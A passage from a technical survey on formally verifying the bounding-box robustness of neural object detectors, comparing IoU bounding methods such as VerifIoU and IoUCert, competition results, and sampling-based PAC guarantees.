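| 10 × 10, shifted in both directions | 4 | 81 | 119 | 0.681 |
| Short in one direction, long in the other | 2 | 80 | 116 | 0.690 |
| Long in one direction, shifted in the other | 4 | 90 | 130 | 0.692 |
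| 12 × 12, around the object | 1 | 100 | 144 | 0.694 |

The minimum is 0.64, which proves the property at a threshold of 0.5. For a square object whose edges can each move by a fraction ρ of its side, the two lower bounds are

$$\text{exact: } (1-2\rho)^2, \qquad \text{naive: } \frac{(1-2\rho)^2}{1+8\rho}$$

The exact bound stays above 0.5 until ρ reaches 14.6%, while the naive bound does so only until ρ reaches 6.5%. The exact method can therefore certify more than twice as much movement, given the same edge ranges from the verifier.

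An error in the clean prediction uses up part of this allowance. Suppose the clean box in the example is 1 pixel too far to the right, and each edge can again move by 1 pixel. The left edge then lies between 0 and 2 pixels inside the object, and the right edge between 0 and 2 pixels outside it. IoU is lowest when both edges are off by 2 pixels, and this minimum is 0.55, down from 0.64.

The method is exact only for the ranges it receives. If noise slides a 10 × 10 box sideways by up to 3 pixels, the true minimum IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. But the separate ranges for the left and right edges also allow a box 4 pixels wide, with an IoU of 0.4, so VerifIoU returns "unknown". If the box can slide by up to 5 pixels, the ranges allow a box with no width and the bound drops to 0, although the true minimum is 0.33.

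### Results on digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on 40 images from each of two datasets. For the easier one, they pasted handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection at random positions on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels. For the other, they used synthetic LARD images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway.

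The runway network has only three convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and four outputs, but its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, nearly all in a single layer. That is more than the 11 million in Brückner and colleagues' SSD model, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

The table shows the share of runway images certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with CROWN supplying the edge ranges.

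| Change | Size | Naive bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The edge ranges matter as much as the IoU calculation. Cohen and colleagues also tried CROWN-IBP, which takes less computation because it uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward substitution only for the output. At noise of 0.0004, CROWN-IBP certified 8.3% of the runway images with the exact bound and none with the naive one. Plain IBP certified no boxes on either dataset. The exact IoU calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, since computing the edge ranges takes far longer.

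The percentages don't all come from 40 images. The runway results for noise and brightness fit 36 images, so 25.0% is 9 images and 97.2% is 35. The contrast results fit 97 images, and they can't come from 40 or fewer because no number in that range gives 69.1%. Cohen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two bounds can still be compared within each row, but the noise and contrast rows may cover different images.

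These changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which is too small for the image file to record. The brightness change of 0.004 is about one level. Real camera noise can easily reach a few levels, so a certificate for it would need ranges many times wider than any in the table.

The brightness results could probably be improved by splitting the perturbation sets, which Cohen and colleagues did not do. A verifier could halve the 0.008 range and certify each half separately. Each half should be about as easy to certify as the range in the 0.004 row. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor.

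Distance also affects the results. Along one simulated approach, a brightness change of 0.002 barely lowered the bound on most of the images shown, but on one image the bound fell to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues conclude that their network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. This is at least partly due to the size of the runway in the image, where its box covers between 70 and 706 pixels across the test images. If the box were square, the tolerable edge movement under the exact bound would be about 1.2 pixels for the smallest runway and 3.9 pixels for the largest. The actual IoU may not fall as low as 0.34, because the edge ranges used to compute the bound may be too wide. VerifIoU produces no counterexamples, so an engineer would need an attack to find out.

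VerifIoU also assumes that the input change does not move the runway in the image. Rossetti (2026), in the blog post *VerifIoU*, suggests replacing the ground-truth rectangle with a polygon when the camera turns, since an upright box around a long, slanted runway mostly contains ground outside the runway. No one has yet used that idea in a certificate, and the exact bound would need a new derivation because the current one assumes boxes with upright edges.

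### The IoU test as part of the network

Raviv and colleagues instead used α,β-CROWN for the whole problem. They first left the detector unchanged and used the verifier for the IoU calculation too. They tested a version of YOLOv5 with 46 million parameters on COCO photographs, shrunk to 64 × 48 pixels to save memory. With noise of 0.01, the verifier found images on which the detector still recognised the object but put the box in the wrong place. Every run ended in such a counterexample or a timeout. Their results therefore contain only refutations, although they write in their conclusion that they proved or refuted the robustness of YOLOv5.

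Their proofs cover small networks for digits and runways. They added the IoU test to the end of each network as extra layers, so the verifier treats it like any other part of the network. For every image they tried, the verifier proved the property at low noise, such as 0.0001, and found a counterexample at high noise, such as 0.01. Noise of 0.01 is only about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

The added layers check whether $I - \tau U$ is positive, which avoids a division. On the 10 × 10 example with τ = 0.5, the quantity to check is

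$$I - 0.5\,U = 1.5\,I - 0.5\,A - 50$$

Its true minimum is 14, reached by the 8 × 8 box. Interval arithmetic gives 1.5 × 64 − 0.5 × 144 − 50 = −26, so removing the division does not by itself solve the problem. Linear relaxation can. The predicted width $w$ and height $h$ lie between 8 and 12, and the overlap's width $w_I$ and height $h_I$ lie between 8 and 10, so

$$wh \le 12w + 8h - 96, \qquad w_I h_I \ge 8w_I + 8h_I - 64$$

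Substituting these gives

$$I - 0.5\,U \;\ge\; 12w_I + 12h_I - 6w - 4h - 98$$

The box and the overlap share edges, so their widths cannot vary independently. Checking the possible edge positions gives the exact minimum, 14. A verifier that carries such expressions back to the image can also track how the edges move together. VerifIoU cannot do this because it uses four separate ranges.

That advantage did not lead to more proofs when Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) compared the added layers with VerifIoU under a limit of five minutes per problem. The comparison appears in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, a later version of the same work.

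| Method | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted | Runways: proved | Runways: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP with naive bound | 207 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP with exact bound | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| IoU test as layers | 183 | 240 | 135 | 259 |

VerifIoU proved more problems than Elboher and colleagues' added layers on both datasets. It took about a hundredth of a second for each problem, while the added layers took 2.7 seconds for digits and 1.6 seconds for runways. Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles far more problems, but the whole advantage comes from counterexamples, which VerifIoU does not look for. Their runway figures also contain an error. The table accounts for only 680 of the 720 problems, and the text gives a total of 434 settled, 40 more than the table. Even if all 40 were proofs, VerifIoU would still have proved many more problems, 263 against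 175.

The comparison leaves out VerifIoU's strongest setting, full CROWN with the exact bound. Elboher and colleagues explain that this setting did not support the noise levels they used. Brückner and colleagues attribute the weakness of the added layers to loose bounds on operations such as maximum, minimum and division. The time limit must matter too, because α,β-CROWN is complete, meaning it would settle every case if given enough time.

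An engineer can use both methods. No problem can have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so running both would settle at least 480 of the 680 digit problems and 522 of the 720 runway problems. The added layers alone settled 423 and 434. It would make sense to start with the exact bound, which is fast, then use an attack and branch-and-bound on the remaining problems.

Elboher and colleagues also varied the IoU threshold for a network that finds German traffic signs. As they raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7, the number of counterexamples at noise of 0.01 rose from 4 to 28 and then 58. At noise of 0.0001, the number of verified images fell from 100 to 84 and then 55. Noise that faint can hardly move a box, so many of the boxes that failed at the 0.7 threshold were probably inaccurate on the clean image.

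Both teams' proofs rely on bounds computed by the auto_LiRPA library. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that auto_LiRPA ignores rounding errors in its own arithmetic. On classifiers with planted backdoors, a verifier built on the library wrongly reported 97% of images as robust.

### Training a detector to be provable

Cohen and colleagues propose extending certified training to detectors and point out that their IoU bound is cheap enough to compute at every training step. A suitable loss would be

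$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}} + \kappa\,\big(1 - \underline{\text{IoU}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean image, $\underline{\text{IoU}}$ is the proved lower bound, and κ sets the balance between them.

In the 10 × 10 example, the 8 × 8 box determines the lower bound, so training would push the inner ends of the edge ranges outwards. The network could do this by becoming less sensitive to noise, which narrows the ranges, or by making its boxes slightly larger. A clean box of 10.2 × 10.2 pixels with the same uncertainty has a minimum IoU of 0.67 instead of 0.64, so the loss rewards boxes that are slightly too large.

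The exact bound can leave training without a useful gradient. When the edge ranges are so wide that the box could have no width, the bound is 0, and small changes to the network's weights leave it at 0. This would happen often at the start of training, because plain IBP could not certify any box on the ordinary networks. Certified training of classifiers usually begins with a tiny perturbation set and gradually enlarges it, and a detector would need the same approach.

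Certified training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. For a landing aid, a network with a proved IoU of at least 0.5 could be less useful than an unproved one that is usually much more accurate. Cohen and colleagues leave the experiments to future work, so they give no figures for this trade-off.

### Keeping the edges together

Set-based reachability addresses the problem of the sliding box. It follows an entire set of images through the network, layer by layer. One way to describe the set is an ImageStar, which consists of a central image $c$, a list of change patterns $v_i$, and linear limits on how much of each pattern to add:

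$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}$$

A brightness change needs only one pattern, which has the value 1 at every pixel and a coefficient $\alpha_1$ between −ε and ε. A convolutional or fully connected layer transforms the central image and each pattern separately, with no loss of precision. Stable ReLUs also lose no precision. For an unstable ReLU, the method can either split the set at zero, as branch-and-bound does, or enclose the result in a larger set, which is faster but less precise.

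At the output, all four edges still depend on the same coefficients. If a brightness change slides a 10 × 10 box sideways by up to 3 pixels, the output set might be $l = \alpha$ and $r = 10 + \alpha$, with α between −3 and 3. Every box in this set is 10 pixels wide, so the minimum IoU is 0.54 and the property holds at a threshold of 0.5. Bounding each edge separately gave a minimum of only 0.4 for the same movement. Pixel noise takes much more computation, because each pixel value needs its own pattern.

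Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza apply ImageStars to detectors in *Robustness verification for object detectors using set-based reachability analysis* (2025). Nirala and Sarkar use a "branch-free" form of IBP for runway detection in *Towards certified object detectors* (2025). Brückner and colleagues say both evaluations are limited to toy models. They also say neither method supports anchor boxes, predictions on several grids, or the nonlinear formulas that turn offsets into box edges, all of which SSD or YOLOv3 would require.

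## Proving robustness for anchor-based detectors

Brückner and colleagues published IoUCert in March 2026 as the first sound verifier for SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. It supports the anchor boxes, multiple grids and nonlinear offset formulas that VerifIoU and the set-based methods do not support. An ordinary verifier first computes lower and upper bounds for each offset and score in the network's raw output. IoUCert then uses these bounds to determine whether the reported box can fail.

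### From offsets to edges

An anchor-based network predicts a box's centre and size, so each edge depends on both. A box centred at $c$ with width $w$ has left edge $l = c - w/2$ and right edge $r = c + w/2$. Computing a separate range for each edge and passing the ranges to VerifIoU ignores the fact that both edges depend on the same $c$ and $w$.

Suppose the object spans pixels 0 to 10, and the verifier finds that the predicted centre lies between 4 and 6 and the width between 9 and 11. The left edge then lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the right edge between 8.5 and 11.5. Treating the two edges as independent allows a box from 1.5 to 8.5, which is only 7 pixels wide, even though the verifier has already shown that the width is at least 9.

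IoUCert keeps the original limits and rewrites them as conditions on the edges. Since $l + r = 2c$ and $r - l = w$,

$$2\underline{c} \le l + r \le 2\overline{c}, \qquad \underline{w} \le r - l \le \overline{w}$$

and likewise for the top and bottom edges. In the example, $l + r$ must lie between 8 and 12 and $r - l$ between 9 and 11, which excludes the 7-pixel box.

Limits on the offsets convert exactly into limits on the box's centre and width, because each formula always increases with its offset, so the lowest width offset gives the lowest width. For the 50-pixel-wide anchor in the first section, a width offset between −0.05 and 0.05 gives a width between about 47.5 and 52.5 pixels. A general-purpose verifier would have to enclose the sigmoid or exponential between straight lines, which loosens the bounds.

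### Finding the lowest IoU

The next step is to find the lowest and highest IoU among all boxes that meet these conditions. Brückner and colleagues use the derivatives of IoU to prove that only a few boxes need checking. There is also a shorter argument. If the top and bottom edges are fixed, and the left and right edges each stay on one side of the object's corresponding edge, then the shared area and the union are both linear in $l$ and $r$. Along any straight line, a ratio of two linear functions only rises, only falls or stays constant, so IoU reaches its lowest and highest values at corners of the region.

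This leaves 13 points on each axis. Four are where a limit on the centre meets a limit on the width. Eight are where one of the four limits meets the position of the object's left or right edge, and the last is the object's own position. In the example, nine of the 13 satisfy all the conditions:

| Origin of the point | Boxes within the limits | Shared length / combined length |
|---|---|---|
| Two limits meet | −0.5 to 8.5, and 1.5 to 10.5 | 0.81 |
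| | −1.5 to 9.5, and 0.5 to 11.5 | 0.83 |
| One edge matches the object's | 0 to 9, and 1 to 10 | 0.90 |
| | 0 to 11, and −1 to 10 | 0.91 |
| Both edges match | 0 to 10 | 1.00 |

The minimum is 0.81, compared with 0.70 for separate edge ranges.

For a full box, IoUCert checks all 169 combinations of the 13 horizontal and 13 vertical points, and this number is the same for every network. If the vertical limits in the example equal the horizontal ones, the lowest IoU is 0.66. Separate edge ranges would allow a 7 × 7 box with an IoU of 0.49, so at a threshold of 0.5 VerifIoU would return "unknown" where IoUCert proves robustness.

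The change of variables also handles the sliding box from the previous section. If a 10-pixel-wide box slides sideways by up to 3 pixels, its centre varies but its width does not, and IoUCert finds the true minimum IoU of 0.54. But IoUCert still treats the four offsets as independent. If a brightness change shrinks the box only when it also moves it to the right, the limits include small boxes on the left that the network never predicts.

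The printed pseudocode for this search contains two errors. It starts the lowest IoU at 0 and the highest at 1, so no box could change either value. Even with the starting values swapped, the code checks whether a box sets a new minimum only if it has not set a new maximum. If the first box had the lowest IoU, the search would miss it and could report a false proof. An implementation should compare every box with both values.

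### Which box the detector reports

An IoU limit for one candidate is useful only if that candidate is the one the detector reports. Take the two score ranges from the first section, [0.5, 0.9] and [0.7, 0.8], where either candidate could win, and add a third candidate with a score in [0.2, 0.6]. The second candidate always scores at least 0.7, so the third can never win. IoUCert keeps every candidate whose highest possible score reaches the largest of the lowest scores, here 0.7, and computes IoU limits for those that remain. It then gives one of three answers:

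- Robust, if every remaining candidate keeps a high enough IoU, they all have the right class, and the top score cannot fall below its threshold.
- Non-robust, if every remaining candidate's IoU is always too low, or they all have the wrong class, or the top score is always below the threshold.
- Unknown in all other cases.

A non-robust answer means that every image in the set fails, so any of them can serve as a counterexample. For a large set, the first answer is often "unknown", and the verifier splits the set and tries again. Li and colleagues explain that splitting helps because the straight lines that enclose each activation function fit more closely on a smaller piece.

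Suppose that, of the two remaining candidates, the first always has an IoU of at least 0.66, but the second could fall to 0.45. The verifier returns "unknown" and halves the brightness range. In the darker half, the scores might narrow to [0.75, 0.9] and [0.70, 0.74], which rules out the second candidate and leaves only the first. In the brighter half, both candidates might remain possible, but the second's lowest IoU might rise to 0.52. The detector is then robust on both halves, and therefore on the whole range. If too many candidates remain, IoUCert can skip the IoU calculation and split the range immediately.

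Brückner and colleagues argue that replacing NMS with the highest-scoring box loses no generality when an image contains one object. This holds if the deployed system also keeps only that box. If it uses NMS and reports every surviving box, it might report the runway correctly but also a second runway in a field. IoUCert would still certify the image, so its certificates do not rule out false alarms.

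### Bounds for LeakyReLU

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor α instead of replacing them with zero. If a neuron's input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the upper line joins the function's end points. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope between α and 1. Earlier work always used α. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines, which is α if $u < |l|$ and 1 otherwise.

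For α = 0.1 and inputs from −2 to 5, a slope of 0.1 leaves an area of 15.75, while a slope of 1 leaves 6.3, or 60% less. Minimizing the area at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest limit at the output, so the verifier can also adjust the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does.

### Results on four detectors

The team built IoUCert into Venus, a complete verifier, and tested it on four models with 50 images each. They trained three on LARD: an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a reduced YOLOv3, with 8.7 million each. The fourth is the small YOLOv2 from VNN-COMP. The table shows how many images they certified for each size of change.

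| Model and input size | Change | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 48 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| | Contrast | 49 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Brightness | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
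| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| | Horizontal blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Nearly all the other images had counterexamples. The experiments covered 5,600 problems, including those for three more blur directions, and only three reached the time limit. For SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, the verifier proved 40 images robust and the other 10 non-robust, taking an average of 731 seconds per image. At the same setting, YOLOv3, though larger, averaged 191 seconds, and YOLOv2 averaged 24. The runway image in the first section, whose IoU falls from 0.89 to 0.11, is a counterexample for YOLOv3.

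If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 levels in an 8-bit image, whereas the largest change in the VerifIoU experiments was about two levels. With 40 successes in a sample of only 50, however, the share of correctly detected images that are robust could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

The larger YOLOv3 is more accurate than the smaller one but less robust to large changes. Its mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, is 71%, compared with 41% for the smaller model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution because the team also cropped the photographs for the 64 × 64 model so that every runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which removed the hardest distant cases.

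In the right-hand column, adding 1 to every pixel should turn any photograph completely white, yet the larger YOLOv3 remained robust on 12 images. A contrast change of 1.0, which can multiply every pixel by zero and turn the image black, made every model fail on every image. The brightness test probably lets pixel values exceed the maximum, which a camera cannot do, so the runway keeps its contrast with the grass however bright the image becomes. In a real overexposed photograph, both may be pure white, and the certificate would not cover that image. Brückner and colleagues do not state the pixel scale or whether they cap the values.

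### Why tighter bounds saved little time

To measure the benefit of their IoU calculation, the team also ran their verifier with VerifIoU's bounds. On SSD at a brightness change of 0.02, their own method made the IoU ranges between 51% and 65% narrower on average, depending on how wide VerifIoU's ranges were. This barely affected the complete runs:

| Brightness change, SSD | Pieces examined, new bounds | Pieces examined, VerifIoU bounds | Seconds per image, new bounds | Seconds per image, VerifIoU bounds |
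|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 | 74 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 1,192 | 1,236 | 405 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 2,027 | 2,103 | 731 | 739 |
| 0.3 | 1,208 | 1,212 | 458 | 459 |

The piece counts appear to be totals for all 50 images, because the easiest runs show exactly 50 pieces and no splits. At a change of 0.1, the average is about 40 pieces per image.

Brückner and colleagues explain the result by weighing the time saved against the extra cost of each calculation. If VerifIoU's bounds need $n$ pieces and the tighter ones avoid $s$ of them, the time saved is

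$$\Delta t = s\,(t_{\text{net}} + t_{\text{IoU}}) - n\,\Delta t_{\text{IoU}}$$

Here $t_{\text{net}}$ is the time to bound the network on one piece, $t_{\text{IoU}}$ is the time for the new IoU calculation, and $\Delta t_{\text{IoU}}$ is how much longer the new calculation takes than VerifIoU's. At a change of 0.1, examining 3.6% fewer pieces should have saved about 27 seconds per image but saved 7. The slower IoU calculation may explain the difference, although some of it could be variation in running times.

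This does not explain why the narrower ranges avoided so few pieces. The team reports that these ranges avoid over 95% of branches where VerifIoU's range is wide, but that measurement includes boxes that can never score highest and so do not affect the answer. Most splits probably happen for other reasons. It may still be unclear which box scores highest, or the offset ranges may be too wide for either method to settle the IoU.

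IoUCert therefore certifies much larger changes than VerifIoU mainly because it splits the brightness range, which VerifIoU did not do. Its tighter IoU bounds contribute little. Adding splitting to VerifIoU's simpler 16-box check should give similar results on these detectors.

### How realistic the detectors are

Brückner and colleagues describe their models as realistic. The models are much closer to real detectors than a network that outputs four edges, but the researchers still had to simplify them. The LARD models take inputs of at most 128 × 128 pixels. If the camera image is 1024 pixels wide, each input pixel spans at least eight pixels of the original's width, so a distant runway may almost disappear.

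The team also replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. Both shrink an image by combining small groups of values, the first by keeping the largest value and the second by taking the mean. A mean is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. For a maximum, it has to allow for several values that could each be the largest. The team trained a 64 × 64 YOLOv3-tiny of each kind to measure the difference:

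| Change | Average-pooling: certified | Mean time | Max-pooling: certified | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 50 | 20 s | 41 | 9 | 970 s |
| Contrast 0.3 | 50 | 39 s | 6 | 44 | 1,751 s |
| Horizontal blur 0.5 | 50 | 32 s | 49 | 1 | 637 s |

Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 only slightly, from 86.9% to 86.6%. This is a good trade for a new detector, but a detector already in service would need retraining, because a certificate for the modified network does not apply to the original.

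What counts as a correct detection also matters. A box that covers exactly half of the runway and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, the threshold Brückner and colleagues give for their YOLOv3 models. In the landing pipeline described in *LARD 2.0* (2026), the next stage finds the runway's corners. If that stage searches only inside the box, it cannot find the corners in the other half of the runway.

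### One parameter or thousands

Every result in the paper and its appendices is for a change with one parameter. Testing can cover such changes quite well without a proof. An 8-bit camera image has at most 51 versions within 25 brightness levels of the original, including the original. Running the detector on all of them takes a moment and checks almost the same property as 12 minutes of verification. A proof is more useful when several parameters vary together, and most useful for pixel noise, which has far too many combinations to test.

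IoUCert accepts pixel noise in principle, but Brückner and colleagues report no results for it. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 independent values, so the verifier would have to split on the neurons instead of the input range.

A study from 2021 gives an idea of the difficulty. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, used Venus on two systems built by Boeing. They describe one as object detection, but the network outputs no boxes. It classifies an image of 255 × 255 pixels as a vehicle or a person, or reports a novel object if neither score is high enough. The network has about 100,000 neurons, and the team had to rewrite part of Venus because it ran out of memory or time while setting up the problem. They tested 20 correctly classified images under pixel noise, with a limit of two hours per image:

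| Noise | Robust | Non-robust | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0001 is a fortieth of one brightness level. Even with noise this small, proofs took about 42 minutes on average. The other Boeing system predicts runway collisions from eight numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles. Venus settled every problem on it in under a second. That network is also much smaller, so the number of inputs only partly explains the difference in time.

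Tools have improved since then. For detectors under pixel noise, the main recent evidence is the small YOLOv2 benchmark, whose property applies before NMS. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report 66 proofs out of 72 for α,β-CROWN, up from 61 the year before. NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding agent, each proved 64. SuperSimple, which tries an attack and a quick proof but never splits, proved only 8. Branch-and-bound clearly helps with pixel noise too, at least on a network this small.

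NNV reported 71 proofs in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 results for this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every problem, so NNV probably proved none. This fits the suspicion that its 2025 results came from its probabilistic mode, but doesn't confirm it. *NNV3* (2026) recommends that mode where a sound analysis is intractable.

### What blocks newer detectors

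Brückner and colleagues name attention layers and anchor-free prediction heads as parts of newer YOLO models that are still hard to verify. Attention lets the network process each part of an image using information from any other part. The network multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, then turns the results into weights with the softmax function. A verifier has to put linear bounds on all these steps, and the errors in those bounds build up quickly.

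The VNN-COMP benchmark for vision transformers, networks built from attention layers, shows how small such networks must still be to be verified. Its two classifiers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of YOLOv3-tiny's, and take images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their designers also replaced one standard layer with another that is easier to verify. With noise of one brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems in 2026. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed images on which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave 10 incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Its result on the transformers could be a real advance, but it needs checking by another method.

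Some anchor-free heads are harder to verify than others. FCOS predicts the distance from a point to each edge of the box, so a verifier can bound the edges directly and use the 16-box check. Some newer YOLO heads instead predict a probability for each of several possible distances and take the weighted average. This adds a softmax for every edge, which the offset formulas in IoUCert do not cover.

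Both parts of IoUCert make assumptions that fail for images with several objects. Candidate selection assumes a single winning box, and the 169-point check assumes that one of the two boxes is fixed, as a ground-truth box is. NMS compares two predicted boxes, and both can move when the image changes. With 240 candidates there are 28,680 such pairs, and whether NMS deletes one box can affect which boxes survive later. Brückner and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

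Input size is a further obstacle. The 2026 competition included a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million input values, the number in a 640 × 640 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its problems. Attacks can therefore succeed at this size, but because all six properties were false, the benchmark could not test whether a tool can prove a true one. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues judged that formal verification was not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

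## Bounding the probability of a miss in full-size detectors

A standard YOLO model takes a 640 × 640 colour image, which has about 1.2 million input values. That is some 150 times as many as in the small YOLO benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on such a model may take more than 5,000 GB of memory. They therefore aim for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee rather than a proof that no allowed change causes a miss. This guarantee means that, with confidence of at least $1-b$, at most a share $a$ of randomly drawn changes causes a miss.

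Here $a$ limits how often the detector fails, and $b$ limits the risk that a detector that fails more often than this passes because of a lucky sample. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, notes that most robustness research concerns the worst case. A PAC guarantee instead limits how often failures occur, so it depends on how the tester samples the input changes.

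### The zero-failure test

The simplest way to bound the probability of a miss requires no knowledge of the network. The tester fixes a noise distribution, for example one that shifts every pixel value independently by up to one brightness level. The tester then draws $N$ noisy copies of the image, runs the complete detector, including NMS, on each copy, and checks whether it misses an object.

Suppose none of the copies shows a miss. If the true share of harmful draws were larger than $a$, each draw would come out clean with a probability below $1-a$, and all $N$ would do so with a probability below $(1-a)^N$. The tester chooses $N$ to make this at most $b$:

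$$(1-a)^N \le b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln b}{\ln(1-a)}$$

With $a = b = 0.01$ the fraction is 458.2. So if 459 independent draws show no miss, the tester can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of draws would cause one.

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% increases the total to only 917 draws when the tester wants to show that at most 1% of draws cause a miss. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more draws. To show with 99% confidence that at most one draw in 100,000 causes a miss, the tester needs 460,515. Engineers use the same test on batches of parts. The documentation for the Python library reliability lists 2,995 trials without a failure for a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.

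A single miss ends the test. A tester who restarts after every miss will eventually get a run without one, even from a bad detector. A tester who wants to tolerate one miss has to decide this beforehand and make 662 draws. Testing many objects also increases the chance that a bad result goes unnoticed. Among 500 objects that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about five would pass the 459-draw test by luck. Dividing $b$ by 500 solves this and raises the number of draws per object only to 1,077.

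The same draws also give a bound on IoU. For each noisy copy, the tester records the highest IoU among the surviving boxes of the right class, or 0 if there are none. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of new draws will score no lower than the worst of the 459.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, did this for classifiers, using the margin between two class scores in place of IoU. Their formula, $N \ge \frac{2}{a}(\ln\frac{1}{b} + 1)$, asks for 1,122 draws at $a = b = 0.01$. That is more than necessary. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a sharper result for a whole class of problems in which one chooses $d$ numbers to satisfy all the sampled conditions. The probability that the chosen numbers fail on more than a share $a$ of new draws is at most

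$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} a^i (1-a)^{N-i}$$

With a single number, such as the lowest IoU, only the first term remains, and it is $(1-a)^N$ again.

Neither formula contains the size of the network or the image. PROVEN, an earlier method that also handles random noise, starts from worst-case bounds, which get looser as networks grow. On networks that classify handwritten digits, Anderson and Sojoudi's method certified noise levels between 7 and 44 times as high as PROVEN did.

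Unlike a proof, a PAC guarantee for noise of up to two brightness levels does not also cover noise of up to one. A proof covers both because the larger set contains the smaller. A PAC guarantee relies on random draws, and when 1.2 million values each vary by up to two levels, practically no draw keeps all of them within one, so the test almost never examines the smaller set. Weaker noise usually does less harm, but the tester has to check that with new draws from the smaller set.

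### Enclosing the outputs

Liu and colleagues use a longer method with three parts. The first encloses the network's raw outputs in a region, with one range for each output. They count 25,200 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a confidence score and 80 class probabilities, which makes about 2.1 million ranges.

They first draw 30,000 noisy images and record, for each output $j$, the largest change $v_j$ from its value on the clean image. They then draw a fresh set of 5,000 and find the smallest factor $c$ by which they must multiply all the recorded changes to cover the new outputs too:

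$$c = \max_{i,\,j} \frac{|F_j(x_i) - F_j(x)|}{v_j}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_i$ is a noisy copy from the second set, and $F_j$ is output $j$. Suppose a score changes by at most 0.04 and a box edge by at most 2 pixels in the first set, and by at most 0.03 and 2.2 pixels in the second. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.1, so $c = 1.1$ and the final ranges are ±0.044 for the score and ±2.2 pixels for the box edge.

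The two sets keep the number of draws low. The first fixes the shape of the region and the second fixes only its scale, so the guarantee concerns a single number however many outputs there are. Liu and colleagues require

$$N \ge \frac{2\ln(1/b)}{a} + 2 + \frac{2\ln(2/a)}{a}$$

draws in the second set. At $a = b = 0.0099$ the terms are 932.4, 2 and 1,072.4, so 2,007 draws are enough, and they use 5,000. Campi and Garatti's exact formula asks for only 464. Read the other way, it shows that 5,000 draws support a stronger claim than the one Liu and colleagues make: at the same confidence, at most 0.1% of random draws produce outputs outside the region. The 30,000 draws in the first set play no part in the guarantee. They make the region fit better.

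### Checking NMS over the whole region

The second part asks whether a good box survives NMS for every combination of outputs in the region. It searches for the single safe candidate described earlier, which must meet two conditions, with a score cut-off of 0.25 and an NMS overlap threshold of 0.45:

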